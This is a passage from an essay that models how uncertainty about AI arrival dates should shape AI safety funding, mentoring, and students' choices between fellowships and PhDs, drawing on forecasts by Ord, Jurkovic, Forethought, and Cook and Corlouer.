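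Ord's argument from expert disagreement is weaker now too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. If the people who expected slow progress have been the most wrong lately, their views should count for less. But predicting AI's abilities a year ahead is easier than predicting when AI will double the rate of scientific progress, so people who did well at the first may not do well at the second.

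People who accept that AI progress has sped up still disagree about dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project can't yet explain why its model so badly underestimated the recent acceleration, and it could make an equally large error in the opposite direction.

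Individual forecasters' medians also go back and forth. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, by Nikola Jurkovic (December 2024), gave a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. Last month, Jurkovic added a note saying the median was "back to roughly the three-year timeline" after the METR report. Anyone who planned a career around each of these estimates would have changed plans at least twice.

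Ord's 1 in 5 chance for the next five years now looks too low, but his wide distribution still seems reasonable. On his figures, the book has to be 1.25 times as good as a project that pays off immediately. If the chance is 50%, the book keeps half its value, so it has to be twice as good. With a two-year median, it keeps 18% of its value. His guess that slow projects remain the best option about half the time is therefore too high for anyone who shares the shortest forecasts.

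### Half on two years, half on ten

Suppose someone can't decide between these views and gives a 50% chance to a two-year median and a 50% chance to a ten-year median. The lead-time model gives the expected years of work from two equally good recruits, one who becomes useful in nine months and one who takes five and a half years:

| | 2-year median | 10-year median | Half on each | Single median of 4.1 years |
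|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit useful in 9 months | 2.2 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Recruit useful in 5.5 years | 0.4 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Break-even quality ratio | 5.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The third column of numbers averages the first two. The combined forecast has a median of about 4.1 years, and the last column shows the result of using that median alone and ignoring the two forecasts behind it.

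About 96% of the slow recruit's expected value comes from the ten-year case. With a two-year median, this recruit has a 15% chance of starting before transformative AI arrives and would then have an average of 2.9 years to work. With a ten-year median, the chance is 68% and the average is 14.4 years. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived when the recruit finishes training, the probability of the ten-year case will have risen from 50% to 82%.

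Using only the median arrival date cuts the slow recruit's estimated value by more than half. It implies that the slow recruit must be 2.3 times as good as the fast one to be worth the wait, when 1.5 times is enough.

The ratio of 1.5 depends on counting work in the distant future. Someone who thinks AI will do nearly all research by the end of 2036, even if it hasn't transformed the world by then, might count only work in the next ten years. The slow recruit then has to be 2.9 times as good, though 89% of their value still comes from the ten-year case.

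If a year's work does three times as much good in the two-year case, the break-even ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Work would have to do 23 times as much good in the two-year case for that case to provide half of the slow recruit's value.

### The case for concentrating on the next two years

Some people think the field should devote nearly all its effort to the possibility of short timelines. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gives a median estimate of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Jurkovic argues that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or "aggressive pacing" within 6 to 12 months, unless the leading company solves alignment during an intelligence explosion. Jurkovic complains that most nontechnical people in AI safety are "not currently pursuing theories of change that are likely to pay off" in that time.

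Jurkovic thinks people in AI safety should press AI companies for a pause and lobby California's government or, if there is a major incident, Congress and the Trump administration. Technical people outside the companies should measure AI progress and investigate incidents, to prepare for a pause and show why one is necessary. Jurkovic would keep some people on alignment and control in case superintelligence does come soon, but doesn't count recruiting and training researchers among the most promising approaches.

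Miles Brundage has given similar advice in AI policy since late 2024. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he repeats a warning from that year that people who can help should be acting immediately or within months, "not planning for ways to have an impact several years from now". He wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the US by the end of 2025, and admits that progress is well behind that goal. Someone who ignored the warning and began a two-year project would be finishing about now, quite possibly in time for it to matter, but would have missed the chance to help in 2025, when Brundage thinks the US lost valuable time.

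The first commenter on the EA Forum copy of Forethought's essay argues more generally that most people "should focus on short timelines", because it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and because an early arrival is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. They also expect work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, but work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI comes soon.

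This commenter gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The mixed forecast gives transformative AI higher odds over the same periods, 37% and 56%. So people can reject Ord's advice without having very short timelines. Much of the dispute is about how much work can achieve if AI arrives early and how much it can achieve if AI arrives late.

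Mowshowitz thinks a plan that presumes we have longer than 2027 is bad, and so is one that "fails without a fallback if things take longer than that".

### Does work achieve more if time is short?

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note Forethought published in January, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that time is. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

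Later arrival dates allow more time for growth to compound. Money earns returns, researchers train other researchers, and earlier findings guide later research. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow to between 2.1 and 6 times their 2027 size. But governments and other funders would probably do more by then too, leaving fewer good opportunities, and the movement could die out or lose its values.

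The note also argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well. Two contributors estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. One put its value 29% higher if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other 54% higher. On the second estimate, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The contributors say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so these figures aren't enough to base a career decision on.

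Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because money is hard to spend well when there is no time to start projects and train people. Outreach to school and university students seems much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027.

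Forethought agrees with the commenter that direct work aimed at short timelines also helps if timelines are long, because it builds a research community that can later move to other problems. This is a good argument for leading with research when the date is uncertain. In the earlier example, a year of research produced one unit of useful work and a fifth of a late recruit. Under the mixed forecast, that year is worth 2.0 units, about half of which comes from the people it attracts. A researcher could choose a project entirely for what it might achieve by 2028 and still help the field grow if AI takes longer. But some long-term work has to start now, and research papers won't replace it. Forethought's example is developing an AI safety community in China.

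### How fast should funders spend?

Cook and Corlouer built their 2022 model for a single funder who wants advanced AI to go well. The funder has stocks of money, research and influence over AI development, and decides each year how much to spend on research and influence and how much to save. Savings grow. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence fades faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. Research and influence together make the world more prepared, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder looks for the spending plan that maximises:

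expected success = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount for other catastrophes. The integral covers every possible date, so the funder never has to choose one. These are the approximate shares of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
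|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if time is short and slower spending if it isn't. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When success is unlikely, a little more preparation barely helps, so a funder with plenty of time saves until it can afford enough preparation to make a difference, but a funder with only a few years can't wait that long.

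When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. The best simple two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

A follow-up paper, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), examined what happens when a funder is wrong about timelines. It combined forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039, a gap close to the present one between the AI Futures Project and Ord. With equal weight on each, the median was 2030, but there was a 25% chance that AI would arrive after 2041. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast and switched to the earlier one gained 40% in expected success. Switching the other way gained 20%. If safety was hard, though, the worst mistake was to be wrongly confident in short timelines. Changing the probability of either forecast by less than ten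 percentage points made almost no difference, so funders don't need to revise their budgets after every small update.

The model has no separate stock of labour. Cook and Corlouer count skilled researchers as part of the research stock, so the funder can turn money into research without waiting for people to train or finding them supervisors. They do assume strongly diminishing returns, so doubling research spending produces only 23% more growth in research. Even so, a recommendation to spend 35% of the money each year isn't evidence that the field has enough mentors to use it. The starting budget is also out of date because it partly relied on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed a few weeks after the model came out.

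Cook and Corlouer's alternative model addresses field growth more directly. In it, a community has a stock of capacity, such as people, skills and trust, which it can let grow or use up on work that helps immediately ("crunching"). If the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, the community should use up to about 3% of its capacity a year on crunching. If the median is 2030, it should use between 5% and 10%.

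That seems to favour growth even on short timelines, but 2030 was eight years away in 2022. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that capacity was growing by 40% a year and that AI had very little chance of arriving in the next few years. They acknowledge that a higher chance of early arrival would justify more crunching at the start. With a two-year median, the community should probably crunch much faster than 10% a year.

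### A funder, a senior researcher and a student

A funder can pay for fast and slow recruitment at once. Suppose both kinds of recruit are equally good and equally expensive, and doubling the number of either kind takes four times the spending. The best split is then proportional to the square of each recruit's expected value. With the mixed forecast, 29% of the money should go to slow recruits. The share would be 4% for a funder certain of the two-year median and 34% for one certain of the ten-year median. If work does three times as much good in the two-year case, the share in the mixed forecast falls to 23%.

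Supporting more PhD students doesn't protect a funder against an early arrival, because if one student is too late, so are all the others who started that year. Under the mixed forecast, transformative AI has a 58% chance of arriving before a slow recruit is ready. Only a mix of fast and slow work protects the funder. A sensible plan would be to fund as many fellows now as good mentors can supervise, support a smaller number of longer projects, and save the money the field can't yet use well.

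Senior researchers can start useful work of their own almost immediately, which is why Forethought wants them to concentrate on the short-timeline case. But they can also help others become useful. Under the mixed forecast, a year spent running a training programme is worth as much as a year of research if it adds the equivalent of about a quarter of a recruit as good as the researcher. Under a forecast with a two-year median, it would have to add about half a recruit.

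Few researchers know whether they could add that many people, but mentoring is a smaller commitment. In the earlier example, a newcomer gives back about twice the time their mentor spends if the median arrival date is two years away, and about eight times under the mixed forecast. A researcher whose own projects are aimed at the next two years could therefore spend some time mentoring without giving up much if AI comes early.

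Students have the longest lead times and can't divide one career between several plans. Under the mixed forecast, a PhD that produces nothing useful until the end is better than a fellowship only if it makes the student's research more than about 1.5 times as good as it would be after the fellowship. If the student produces good safety research from the third year, 1.25 times is enough. So a PhD on a safety topic is a reasonable choice for someone who would learn a lot from it, although with a two-year median the same student's research would have to be 2.2 times as good.

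Some students could do a fellowship first and apply for a PhD later. They would then have done some useful work if transformative AI came early, and would know more about timelines before committing several years. If two years passed without it, the probability of the ten-year case would rise from 50% to 64%.

Students who take the long route should also expect the field to change before they finish. Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years ago, and that different companies and technologies may lead by 2035. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if artificial general intelligence didn't arrive until 2050. This gives students another reason to choose a supervisor who can teach them to pick problems and design experiments, even if another group knows more about this year's models.
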